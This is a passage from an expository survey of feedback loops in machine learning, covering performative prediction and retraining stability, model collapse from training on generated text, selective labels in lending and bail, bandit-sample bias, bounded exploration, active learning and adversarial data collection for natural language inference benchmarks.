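Retraining still ends at 20, because it only matches the prediction to the average. The risk there is 0 + 3² = 9. The lowest risk is at θ = 9.8/0.52, or about 18.85, where it is 0.33 + 8.32 = 8.65. Predicting slightly too low reduces the risk because it leads to less promotion and more predictable viewers.

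Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, give a general formula for this kind of example. If the average responds to the prediction with slope μ < 1 and the standard deviation with slope σ > 0, the stable model's risk exceeds the optimal model's by a fraction σ²/(1 − μ)². The excess here is 0.01/0.25, or 4%. If μ were 0.9, the excess would be 100%. Retraining would still converge, but to a prediction of 100 with a risk of 121, while the optimal prediction of 45 would have a risk of 60.5. In their setting, the stable and optimal models are the same when only the average responds to the prediction.

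Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the difference in loss between two models into a part due to learning and a part due to steering. In the example, moving from 20 to 18.85 would raise the loss on the existing data by 1.33, which is the learning part, but the resulting change in viewers would lower it by 1.68, which is the steering part. An operator who looks only at the existing data sees the increase and stays at 20. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data contain no evidence against them. A model with low performative risk can still be bad for users, because it can achieve that low risk by making people easier to predict.

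The stable model can even be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that this can happen when εβ/γ lies between one half and 1, where retraining converges. Suppose a newspaper chooses an amount θ of local coverage between 0 and 10. The coverage costs θ² and earns 2θz, where z is readers' interest, and interest adjusts to 0.75θ. An editor who treats the latest measure of interest as fixed maximizes expected profit by setting θ equal to z, so each review cuts coverage by a quarter. Actual profit, which is 0.5θ² once interest adjusts, falls from 50 at full coverage towards zero.

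Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This is reassuring if the feedback is weak. In the newspaper example, L is 20, so the bound is 15, which is larger than the whole range of choices.

Kabra and Patel show that a penalty on large predictions can correct the error. In the series example, adding 0.031θ² to the loss makes retraining settle at 18.85 instead of 20. But calculating that coefficient requires knowing how both the average and the spread respond to the prediction, and an operator who knew that could calculate the optimal model directly.

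### Cutoffs and departures

The contraction theorem assumes that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case where this assumption fails. In a school version of their example, identical students all graduate if the school predicts a chance of graduating below one half, because they then get extra help, and all fail to graduate otherwise. A prediction of 0 leads to outcomes of 1, and retraining then gives a prediction of 1, which leads to outcomes of 0. Retraining alternates between these two predictions forever, and no stable model exists. The optimal prediction is one half.

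*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice", because doctors and schools often base decisions on cutoffs. It cites evidence that graduation rates in Wisconsin's public schools jump at the cutoff for extra help.

But that jump happens to individual students and doesn't by itself make the whole distribution jump. Suppose 1,000 students have predicted chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a new model lowers every prediction by one percentage point. About ten more students fall below the cutoff and get help. If help raises their chance of graduating by 20 percentage points, about two more graduate. The distribution map is smooth here, although ε could still be large if many students were close to the cutoff or the help were very effective. The smooth theory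 fails when many people share a score, as with coarse risk categories or a model that gives everyone in a group the same score.

Departures work similarly. Each person either stays or leaves, but people lose patience at different error rates, so the share who stay can change smoothly. The theorem also requires that this share not respond too strongly to errors. In the two-group example of Hashimoto and colleagues, the retention function is smooth, yet whichever group starts out larger ends up dominating the model. A contraction would lead to the same model from any start, so the response must be too strong for the theorem to apply. The theorem better describes services where errors cause few departures compared with ordinary turnover, and it poorly describes those where customers can all switch to a competitor at once.

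*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) treats groups that grow or shrink with a model's accuracy as a case of stateful performative prediction, because who remains depends on the previous population as well as on the model.

### Populations that remember earlier models

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, which takes both the current distribution and the new model:

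next distribution = Tr(current distribution; θ).

In one version, each round a fraction δ of the population responds to the new model and the rest of the distribution stays the same. In another, several groups learn about a new model at different speeds, so some are still reacting to an old one. The goal is to reach a stable pair, a model and a distribution that leave each other unchanged.

Gradual adjustment by the audience can slow convergence or prevent divergence. If 20% of the series' audience responds each week and the slope is 0.5, retraining still converges to 20, but the gap shrinks by 10% a round instead of 50%. With a slope of −1.2, retraining diverges if everyone responds immediately but converges quickly if half respond each round, because the half that hasn't yet responded damps the swings.

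Memory can also amplify the population's response to a model. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the next average is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the current average and θ is the model's prediction. With ε = 0.6 and no memory term (εd), the next average would be 1 + 0.6θ, and retraining would settle at 2.5. With the memory term, each retrained prediction is 1 plus 1.2 times the last one, so retraining diverges. Raising the prediction by one unit and holding it there raises the average by 0.6 at first and by 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5 in the long run. The condition for convergence tightens from ε < γ/β to ε < 1/(1 + β/γ). For squared loss, this lowers the limit on ε from 1 to 1/2.

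An operator could wait for the population to settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues show that this can reduce the number of retrainings when groups respond at different speeds, though it takes a similar number of rounds overall. Waiting doesn't help in the example above, where the population's response is too strong even after it settles.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends these methods to systems that learn from rewards how to act, such as a chatbot whose users slowly adapt to it. Under its new method, the operator waits between retrainings but uses data from several of the rounds in between. In simulations, this converged much faster than retraining every round or waiting and using only the latest data. The proofs require a finite number of situations and actions, a limited response by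 the environment to both the new policy and the past, and a sufficiently large penalty in the training objective. Because of the penalty, the solution only approximates the one the operator originally wanted.

### Stability without a smooth response

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), a second paper by the same pair, removes every condition on how people respond. But its solution is a mixture of models instead of a single one, and the operator draws a model at random for each decision.

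The result depends on regret, which is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the single model that, in hindsight, would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm makes average regret per round tend to zero whatever data arrive. Gradient descent does this for convex losses if the gradients and the range of parameters are bounded, and retraining on all past data does it for strongly convex losses. For bounded losses, Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of all the models such an algorithm has deployed is stable, up to an error equal to the average regret. Each model was tested on data it had produced, so the pooled data resemble what the mixture would produce. If no single model does much better than the deployed models on the pooled data, none will do much better than the mixture on the mixture's data.

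In the school example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest data gives predictions of 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, which converge to one half. This is also the optimal prediction. The outcomes, however, continue to alternate between everyone graduating and nobody graduating.

Common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops, as Farina and Perdomo conclude, but only in a narrow sense. If the platform caps predictions at 100 minutes for the earlier series with a slope of 1.2, a model retrained on the latest data reaches the cap on the seventh retraining. A model retrained on all past data, which is a no-regret method, also reaches it, after about 160 rounds. Users then watch for 130 minutes on average, and 100 is the best permitted prediction, so the model is stable. The operator has no reason to retrain, but viewing has risen from 10 minutes to 130.

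The guarantee extends to cases where the older conditions are hard to meet, including populations with any kind of memory and several operators who affect the same people. An earlier theorem for several operators required the squares of their εβ/γ values to add up to less than 1. Two platforms with values of 0.8 would each settle if they operated alone, but that theorem doesn't cover them together because the squares add up to 1.28. The new theorem requires only that each platform use a no-regret algorithm.

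Deploying many models is hard. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their paper on minimal deployments gives a method for convex losses that needs roughly d·log(1/a) deployments to reach an error of a for a model with d parameters, while the number for the no-regret approach grows as a power of 1/a. They also show that their method's number is close to the minimum when high accuracy is the goal. Since this number grows with d, the reduction in deployments matters most for small models. If the older conditions hold and εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model.

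### Does retraining find real quality?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, keeps a single model and allows strong feedback, but makes a specific assumption about outcomes. The average outcome for a case x is

αf*(x) + βh(x),

where h(x) is the deployed prediction and f*(x) is a stable signal, such as the quality of a video, that no model influences. (This β is the strength of the feedback, not the smoothness of the loss.) Deployment may also change how often each kind of case appears, as long as no kind disappears and no new kind arrives.

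Hardt adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the squared loss. The next prediction is then (αf* + βh)/(1 + δ), and retraining settles whenever the absolute value of β is below 1 + δ. For the series with a slope of 1.2, setting δ to 0.5 makes the prediction settle at 33.3 minutes. For a second series with the same slope, which users would watch for 5 minutes without promotion, it settles at 16.7. These predictions have the correct two-to-one ratio but are too low, since users actually watch for 50 and 25 minutes. Hardt claims only that retraining finds the direction of the signal, which is enough to rank cases correctly.

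A platform could also recover the signal, meaning the minutes that users would watch without promotion. Starting from 0, the first two retrained predictions are 6.67 and 12, so the prediction rises by 6.67 and then by 5.33. Dividing the second increase by the first gives 0.8, and multiplying that by 1 + δ gives the feedback strength, 1.2. Subtracting the feedback from the data leaves a signal of 10 minutes. This works only if the signal and the feedback strength stay the same between rounds.

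The platform can also rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that this recovers the ranking under positive feedback of any strength, unless the first model is the exact opposite of the signal. For example, if clicks depend 90% on a video's position and 10% on its quality, retraining still ends up ranking by quality.

The ranking result assumes that the feedback is the same for every case, but real items probably differ in how much they gain from promotion. Hardt also analyses feedback that varies, and finds that retraining can still converge but need not follow the signal. Suppose one series is worth 10 minutes and has a feedback of 0.5, while another is worth 8 minutes and has a feedback of 0.7, perhaps because its thumbnail makes promotion more effective. Without a penalty, they settle at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 and 8/(1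 − 0.7) = 26.7, so the worse series ranks first.

### Models trained on their own output

A language model that trains on text from earlier models is in the same kind of loop. Taori and Hashimoto warned in 2023 that such loops could amplify the biases in a dataset, and Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that repeated training on generated text makes models degrade and eventually collapse. Other researchers found that year that adding fresh real data, or keeping the old real data, can stabilise the loop. Hardt shows that if a fraction λ of each training set comes from the current model and the rest is fresh real text, the gap between the model's word probabilities and the real ones is multiplied by λ each round. With 10% real text (λ = 0.9), 22 rounds remove about 90% of the gap. If developers also keep all earlier generated text, the gap shrinks far more slowly with the same 10%, and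 halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

These formulas assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they leave out one way that models collapse. They imply that a model retrained without fresh text stays as it is, but with finite data it can lose rare words. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and a model that learned only by counting words in that sample would never produce it again.

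### Learning from a sample that also reacts

Kabra and Patel prove that ordinary retraining never fully converges if every round uses a finite sample of the same size. If the platform samples 100 users a round and their viewing times have a fixed standard deviation of 3 minutes, the prediction keeps varying around 20 minutes with a standard deviation of about 0.35 minutes. With a slope of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the feedback carries more of each error into later rounds, and the standard deviation roughly doubles to 0.69 minutes. The operator can remove the error by collecting larger samples over time, or by penalising changes from the previous model more heavily each round.

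A larger sample doesn't help if the people in it respond differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation company that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population defies them. If test users of the video platform respond with a slope of 0.5, but heavy promotion puts off the wider public, whose slope is −0.2, the platform will settle on 20 minutes during the test and see 6 minutes after release.

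Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the size of such errors. They assume a random initial sample, bounded data and parameters, and a continuous response from people, but they don't assume that the sample and the population respond alike. The limits depend on the size of the sample and on the share of people in it whose behaviour changed, which the company can observe. Retraining on data the model has already altered can tighten these limits. They cover the worst case, so actual errors may be much smaller.

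An example based on German employment records from 1975 to 2017 illustrates the limits on the error. In the example, job centres in one region use a model to find people at risk of long-term unemployment and offer them training, and the agency wants to know how well the model would work nationally. As the agency acts on the predictions by training more people, the limit on the error grows, and the agency has less assurance that the model will work elsewhere.

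## What goes wrong when outcomes are seen only for accepted cases?

Courts and hospitals have the same problem as lenders, who see outcomes only for the people they accept. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge grants bail, and a hospital learns a patient's diagnosis only if a doctor orders the test. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The decision-maker usually has a description of everyone, including those it turned away, but outcomes for only some of them.

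Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the court's records. The judge, who also sees them in person, releases 80, and 10% of those fail to return. The judge detains the other 20, who seem less reliable, and 40% of them would have failed to return. A model that learns from the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for anyone with this record, but the true figure for all 100 is 16%. More data from the same judge wouldn't correct the error. Without an assumption about the 20 detained defendants, the records narrow the figure only to between 8% and 28%.

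Selective labels also make it hard to test a new system because the test data come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Lakkaraju and colleagues get around this by using differences in how many defendants judges release. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%, a model can pick more defendants to detain from among those the lenient judge released, until its release rate is also 80%. The outcomes of everyone it releases are on record, so researchers can compare its failures with those of the stricter judge. This works only if the two judges get similar cases, and it can't test a model that would release people whom even the lenient judge detained.

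### A biased average

Even a simple average can be wrong if early results determine whether anyone collects more data. Suppose an option yields 1 or 0 with equal chance, and an experimenter tries it a second time only if the first try yielded 1.

- Half the time, the first try pays 0 and the average is 0.
- A quarter of the time, the tries pay 1 and then 0, for an average of 0.5.
- A quarter of the time, both tries pay 1, for an average of 1.

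The expected average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, although the option's true average is 0.5. A lucky start leads to another try, which tends to bring the average back down, but after an unlucky start there is no further try that could raise it.

Bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options and favour those that have paid well, produce the same bias. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that under two natural conditions on how the algorithm chooses, the average for each option is too low in expectation, unless the number of tries doesn't depend on that option's results. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of the error:

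bias = −Cov(average, number of tries) / E[number of tries].

In the example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of tries is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125. An experimenter who tested 1,000 such options this way could avoid this bias by dividing the total payoff, about 750, by the total number of tries, about 1,500. This pooling isn't possible with a single option.

Other rules push the average up. If the experimenter keeps trying the option until it succeeds once and then stops, the expected average is 0.69. Reporting only the best-looking option has a similar effect. If ten options are all worth 0 and the experimenter measures each once, with an error whose standard deviation is 1, the best one will appear to be worth about 1.5 on average. Shin and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that averages from bandit data are always too low, since an experimenter may favour promising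 options, stop early and report only the winner in the same experiment.

The bias can shrink extremely slowly. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, studied UCB1, a standard algorithm that gives less-tried options a larger bonus. When two options are equally good and their payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the leading term of their formula puts the bias at about 13% of a standard error after 1,000 rounds. Halving that takes about a trillion rounds. By the same formula, an option that is clearly worse than the best has about twice as much bias relative to its own standard error. Only an option that is better than all the others has much less bias. Algorithms that explore more have less bias but choose worse options more often.

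Ordinary confidence intervals can fail too, because they are calculated as if estimates from repeated experiments followed a bell curve. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) describes an experiment with two equally good options. After a short trial of both, the option that happens to look better gets, say, 90% of the remaining participants. With inverse-probability weighting, each later observation adds about nine times as much variance to an option's estimate if that option lost the trial. Over many repetitions, the estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow bell curve and a wide one.

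Bibaut and Kallus review three kinds of remedy. Analysts can reweight the observations to even out their variance, which restores the bell curve. They can use intervals that hold at every moment of the experiment, though these are often wide. Or they can work out the distribution that the adaptive rule produces and build the interval from that. Praharaj, Chang and Khamaru (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, add a method for the average payoff of the algorithm itself, which earlier methods don't cover. They fit a simulator to the data and run the algorithm in it.

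Researchers often don't check for these problems. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, reviewed 36 health and biostatistics studies of experiments that adapt to results. Where a measure was relevant, 26 of 32 studies evaluated statistical power numerically, but only 8 of 35 did so for bias and 5 of 12 for how often confidence intervals contained the true value.

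### Cutoffs that never correct themselves

A lender with a fixed cutoff behaves much like the experimenter who gives up after one failure. Suppose it lends only to people with scores above 700, although lending would be profitable down to 620, and everyone above 700 repays. Its model makes no mistakes on the data it has, so the lender sees no reason to lower the cutoff. Lenders tend to correct a cutoff that is too low because defaults soon reveal the problem, but one that is too high can last indefinitely.

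In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove that a lender never reaches the best rule, however much data it collects, if its initial rule is stricter than the best one and no updated rule accepts anyone the previous rule rejected. Learning algorithms that change the rule only in response to mistakes meet the second condition whenever they make no mistakes, because the rule then stays the same.

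They also simulated a new bank that needs 70% of its loans to be repaid. The bank started with a cutoff between 500 and 800, collected repayment data on the people above it from a sample of 10,000 scores, and trained an ordinary statistical model to set a new cutoff. Starting at 650 or higher led to essentially useless decisions however much data the bank collected, while lower starting cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal ones. So a cutoff doesn't always make an error permanent, because the model may extrapolate correctly to people below it, but the bank can't check this from its own records because they contain no repayment data on those people.

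Accepting some people at random solves this problem. If every kind of applicant has some chance of a loan, inverse-probability weighting can correct for the unequal chances, and Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the resulting data are enough to find the best rule. A bank could accept everyone who looks safe and a few of the rest, chosen at random or even on a fixed schedule, such as every hundredth applicant who would otherwise be refused.

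### What exploration costs, and who pays

In the earlier lending example, the bank gained 1 from a repaid loan and lost 4 on a default. Out of 1,000 members of group A, it lent to the top 200 and expected to earn 100. Suppose it also accepts 2% of the others at random. It then makes about six loans in the middle band and ten in the bottom band, with an expected loss of 23, nearly a quarter of its profit from the group. About six of the ten bottom-band borrowers will default and lose 150 points each from their credit scores. The bank also learns rather little, since each of these loans represents 50 applicants.

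The ethics of exploration depend on the setting. For a hospital, exploration may mean testing some patients who seem healthy, which is often inexpensive and harmless. For a court, it means releasing some defendants it would otherwise detain, who may commit crimes that hurt other people. Kilbertus and colleagues call fully random decisions unacceptable or unethical in practice, since they would involve "releasing defendants by a coin flip", and say that even limited randomness in criminal justice needs a wider ethical discussion. But a strict cutoff also harms people, because it permanently excludes loan applicants who would have repaid, and without exploration nobody finds out how many there are.

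Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, reduce the cost by limiting how far below the cutoff the lender may go. They assume that the lender starts with a biased estimate of where people's scores lie. Suppose it believes that people who would default have a median score of 600, with scores spread symmetrically around it, and its cutoff is 650. The method then works as follows:

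1. The lender sets a floor of 550, so that by its own estimate half the defaulters between the floor and the cutoff have scores below 600.
2. It accepts everyone above 650 and a random share of the people between 550 and 650.
3. If the defaulters it finds in that range have a median score of 590, it lowers its estimate to 590 and recalculates the floor and the cutoff.

Once the estimate is right, about as many defaulters score above it as below it, so it stops moving. Yang and colleagues prove that the method converges to the true value if the scores have a single peak, only one feature of their distribution is unknown, and the cutoff stays between the estimates for defaulters and repayers. A lender that never explores sees only high scorers, so its estimates end up too high.

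In simulations, exploring without a floor corrected the estimates faster and led to fewer wrong decisions overall. But it also accepted people far below the cutoff, and exploring with a floor did better when such mistakes were given more weight. In a test with census data, one group had only 1,080 people with high incomes, and the estimate for them was still wrong when the data ran out. Yang and colleagues also note that their fairness rules cover only the ordinary decisions, so the extra acceptances may be spread unevenly between groups.

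### Retraining on accepted cases alone

*Fair Decisions* and *Bounded Exploration* both assume that the population doesn't react to the model. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues study selective labels when the population does react. They keep the fixed cutoff, so their lender makes no random loans.

In the first example, the population never changes, but retraining still leads to the worst possible result. Every applicant would repay. A feature x equals −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model has one parameter θ, limited to values between 0 and some maximum B. It predicts that an applicant repays with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θx)), and the lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least one half.

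If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the best permitted model would be θ = 0. It predicts 50% for everybody, which is too low, but any larger θ would make the predictions worse for the 90%. At θ = 0 the lender accepts all applicants. Suppose instead that the lender starts with θ slightly above 0. The 90% fall just below the cutoff, so the lender sees outcomes only for the 10%, who all repay. Raising θ improves the predictions for them, so retraining moves θ all the way to B. If B is 5, the model predicts a 0.7% chance of repayment for the 90%, and the lender refuses them all.

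This model is artificially limited because it can't predict a high chance of repayment for both kinds of applicant. But the lender's data contain no sign of a problem, because the model's predictions are nearly perfect for the people the lender accepts.

### Assuming the worst about the people refused

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep the refused applicants in the training data and to be pessimistic about their missing outcomes. Suppose the lender knows that an applicant's true chance of repaying, p, is between l and u. If the loss is ℓ₁ when the applicant repays and ℓ₀ when they default, the expected loss is

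ℓ₀ + pΔ, where Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀.

This is a straight line in p, so it is highest at either l or u. Taking the higher of the two would put a kink in the loss, so the method uses a smooth formula that is always slightly higher:

ℓ₀ + log(exp(lΔ) + exp(uΔ)).

For accepted applicants, it uses the ordinary loss with the real outcome.

In effect, the formula fills in a repayment chance between l and u, leaning towards whichever end is worse for the model. For example, if a model predicts a 20% chance of repayment and the true chance is between 10% and 30%, training treats the applicant's chance as about 21%. If the lender knows nothing, so l is 0 and u is 1, training fills in 80%, the opposite of the prediction. Refused applicants then pull the model towards predicting 50%, which is cautious but not very informative.

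The distance between this method's next model and the one that full outcomes would give depends on how many people the lender refuses and how little it knows about them. For a standard logistic model, that distance is at most

(R/γ) × E[(1 − O)(u − l)].

Here O is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for refused ones, R is the greatest possible length of an applicant's feature vector, and γ is the strong convexity of the loss. If R/γ is 4, the lender refuses 40% of applicants, and the interval for each refused applicant is 0.1 wide, then the distance is at most 4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. With no knowledge about the refused applicants, it could be as large as 1.6.

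These errors can build up over repeated retraining. Suppose that retraining on full outcomes would shrink the model's distance from the stable model to at most η times its previous value each round, with η < 1. Errors of at most κ per round then add up to at most κ(1 + η + η² + …) = κ/(1 − η). With κ = 0.16, the model eventually stays within 0.32 of the stable model if η is 0.5, and within 1.6 if η is 0.9. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model settles, and the stable model may itself be far from the best one.

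Past acceptances can narrow the intervals. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that the chance of repaying differs by at most L for each unit of distance between two applicants. Suppose L is 0.01 per point of credit score, and people with a score of 60 have repaid 70% of the time. Someone with a score of 50 must have a chance between 60% and 80%, and someone with a score of 20 a chance between 30% and 100%. Loans made under any earlier model count, so a lender that was once more lenient can still use the data from those loans. The basic version requires that the same features always imply the same chance of repayment. An extension allows the chance to depend on the model, but widens the intervals the more the model differs from earlier ones.

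### The lending simulation

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on the 2003 credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In each of 400 rounds, 100,000 people applied, and their scores rose or fell depending on their chance of repaying and on how favourably the model rated them. The lender's objective included a penalty for rating one racial group higher than the other. For comparison, they retrained a model for 400 rounds with everyone's outcomes and treated the result as the stable model.

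The average width of the interval for refused applicants quickly fell to about 0.1 and ended at 0.08. The robust method finished 0.212 away from the stable model, closer than any competing method, and its loss was close to that of the lender with full outcomes. Training on accepted applicants alone did worse. Pooling the accepted applicants from the last three rounds hardly helped, because the same kinds of people were missing each time.

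A method that repeatedly estimates the missing outcomes and retrains on its estimates did better. When the population reacted more strongly, its loss matched that of the lender with full outcomes, although it was farther from the stable model than the robust method was. A fourth competitor, which weights by acceptance probabilities, diverged. That comparison isn't very informative, because the method requires every applicant to have some chance of acceptance, and many applicants had no chance under the cutoff.

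All these results for the robust method used the true value of L, 0.15. The researchers then repeated the test with wrong values of L.

| Value of L used | Distance to the stable model |
|---|---|
| 0.075 (half the true value) | 0.159 |
| 0.1125 | 0.187 |
| 0.15 (true value) | 0.212 |
| 0.1875 | 0.241 |
| 0.225 | 0.282 |
| 0.287 (estimated from random loans) | 0.363 |

Values that were too low gave better results because they made the intervals narrower, and most of the intervals apparently still contained the truth. But the guarantee no longer applies at such values, and in another population the intervals might miss badly. The loss was about 0.336 in the first five rows and only 0.001 higher in the last, so the differences in distance had little practical effect here.

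A lender with a fixed cutoff can't learn L from its own records. Repayment might decline gently as scores fall towards the cutoff and then collapse just below it, and the records would look the same as if the gentle decline continued. An expert could supply a cautious upper limit on L. Otherwise the lender has to accept some people at random, which is the expense that the method seemed to avoid. The estimate of 0.287 came from 2,000 random acceptances, and even 10,000 gave 0.207. Both estimates also assumed a particular shape for the relation between features and repayment, and the simulation didn't match that shape exactly.

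The guarantees also assume unlimited data and a decision that depends only on recorded features. A bank that applies a formula may decide from recorded features alone, but the judge who sees defendants in person doesn't. Released and detained defendants with the same record can then differ in risk, so outcomes for released defendants no longer set reliable limits for detained ones.

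## What happens when new data are collected where the last model failed?

A lender that explores accepts a few risky applicants to learn about people it would otherwise never observe. Developers of image and language models often go further and gather most of their new data where the current model does badly. They pay for labels on cases where the model's predictions are uncertain, sample more from the group on which it performs worst, or ask people to write examples that it gets wrong. These practices can improve the next model, but the data they produce differ from what users normally send.

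### Labelling the uncertain cases

In active learning, a developer has a large pool of unlabelled cases but can label only some of them, for example because a radiologist has to read every scan. Choosing the most informative cases can reduce the number of labels needed, but the model's error on the labelled cases no longer estimates its error in use.

Suppose 10% of a very large pool of photographs are blurry, and a model gets 40% of the blurry ones wrong and 5% of the sharp ones. Its error rate on the whole pool is 8.5%. If half the photographs chosen for labelling are blurry, its error rate on the labelled photographs is 22.5%. Inverse-probability weighting, as with patrol and loan data, brings the estimated error rate for the whole pool back to 8.5%.

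But nobody pays to label the same photograph twice, so the pool changes after every choice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that the simple weights are then biased, and they derive others that aren't. For the mth of M labelled cases from a pool of N, the weight is

v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the probability of choosing that case at that step. All the weights are 1 if the developer chooses uniformly at random or labels the whole pool. If the first of 100 labels from a pool of 1,000 goes to a case with five times the average chance of selection, that case gets a weight of 0.28 instead of the 0.2 that simple weighting would give.

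As with patrols, the correction requires every remaining case to have some chance of selection. Many active-learning methods always take the top-ranked case, so the others have no chance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing a case at random a small fraction of the time.

Correcting the bias during training helped with linear regression, where each data point affects the whole fitted line. With neural networks, it was sometimes useless or even harmful, apparently because the extra emphasis on informative cases counteracts overfitting. Estimating a network's error from actively chosen cases still requires the weights, and those cases should be ones the network hasn't trained on.

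### Sampling from the worst-served group

In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) choose new data by group to make the highest group loss as low as possible. Their procedure measures the model's loss on a fixed comparison set for each group, draws a new case from the group with the highest loss, adjusts the model slightly to fit it, and repeats. For convex losses, they prove that the average of the models produced over T steps approaches this goal, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T plus an error that depends on the size of the smallest comparison set. In a version that reweights existing data instead of drawing new cases, the training error shrinks as 1/T.

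Suppose the model is a single number, 90% of users need it to be 0, the other 10% need it to be 1, and the loss is squared distance. Ordinary training returns 0.1, which gives the large group a loss of 0.01 and the small group a loss of 0.81. Sampling new data from whichever group has the higher loss moves the model to 0.5, where both losses are 0.25 and about half the new data come from the small group.

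The procedure can go wrong if one group is hard to predict whatever the model does. Suppose noise adds 2 to the small group's loss. That group now always has the higher loss, so every new case comes from it and the model moves to 1. The small group's loss falls from 2.81 to 2, while the large group's rises from 0.01 to 1. Abernethy and colleagues suggest blending each group's data with data from the whole population. With a half-and-half blend, the model stops at 0.55, where the small group's loss is about 2.20 and the large group's is about 0.30.

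### Examples written to fool the model

In adversarial data collection, people write new examples to make a model fail. The best-known dataset of this kind comes from *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Workers received a passage and a target label, wrote a statement to fit the label, and saw at once whether the model had misclassified it. If it had, two other people checked the label, and a third settled disagreements. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data, and workers tried to fool that model in the next round.

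The models became harder to fool. Verified errors fell from 18.3% of statements in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and to 6.9% in the third on the same kind of passage. BERT, the model targeted in the first round, initially scored 0% on that round's test set. Training it on data from the first two rounds raised its accuracy there to 57% and barely changed its accuracy on an ordinary test.

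The starting score was 0% because the test set contained only statements that had fooled BERT. Workers trying to fool BERT had caused a verified error with fewer than one statement in five. Selecting statements this way also distorts comparisons between models. RoBERTa, the second round's target, beat BERT on ordinary tests, but on the second round's test set the attacked RoBERTa models scored 19.3%, while a BERT model with less training data scored 28.9%.

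It is less clear that adversarial examples make good training data. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised study in which some workers were assigned to write ordinary questions and others questions that would fool a model. Training on the adversarial questions usually improved results on other adversarial tests but worsened them on a collection of 12 datasets from other sources.

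Their data also help to separate the effect of having workers write adversarial questions from the effect of keeping only the questions that fooled the model. The researchers trained BERT on equally large sets of questions and tested it on data like those used for the original model. It answered 48.6% exactly right after training on ordinary questions, 46.4% after training on a random selection of the adversarial workers' questions, and 34.5% after training only on questions that had fooled the model. Most of the drop here therefore came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. Adding the 23,100 original training examples brought all three scores to about 72%, though the disadvantage of adversarial data on outside datasets largely remained.

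Running more rounds of data collection may help. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds on ten passages and tested the results on about 1,000 statements that experts had written without a model. Ordinary data gave the best results after four rounds, but progress then levelled off. By the end, a model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data. The adversarial data came from workers trying to fool a model, and updating that model every round worked better than keeping it fixed. The training data included statements that had failed to fool the model, which may have avoided some of the damage seen in the question-answering study. Ten passages are also far easier to cover thoroughly than everything a real service might receive.

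### How far can the alternation go?

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, model this process mathematically. A dynamic benchmark alternates between fitting a model and collecting data that challenge it:

1. Developers fit a model that errs on at most a fraction ε of the current data.
2. Annotators supply the cases in the underlying population that this model gets wrong, in their natural proportions.
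3. The next dataset mixes the original data with the errors of every model so far, in equal parts.

At the end, the models vote on each case. The theory assumes unlimited data, ideal annotators and the existence of a perfect classifier.

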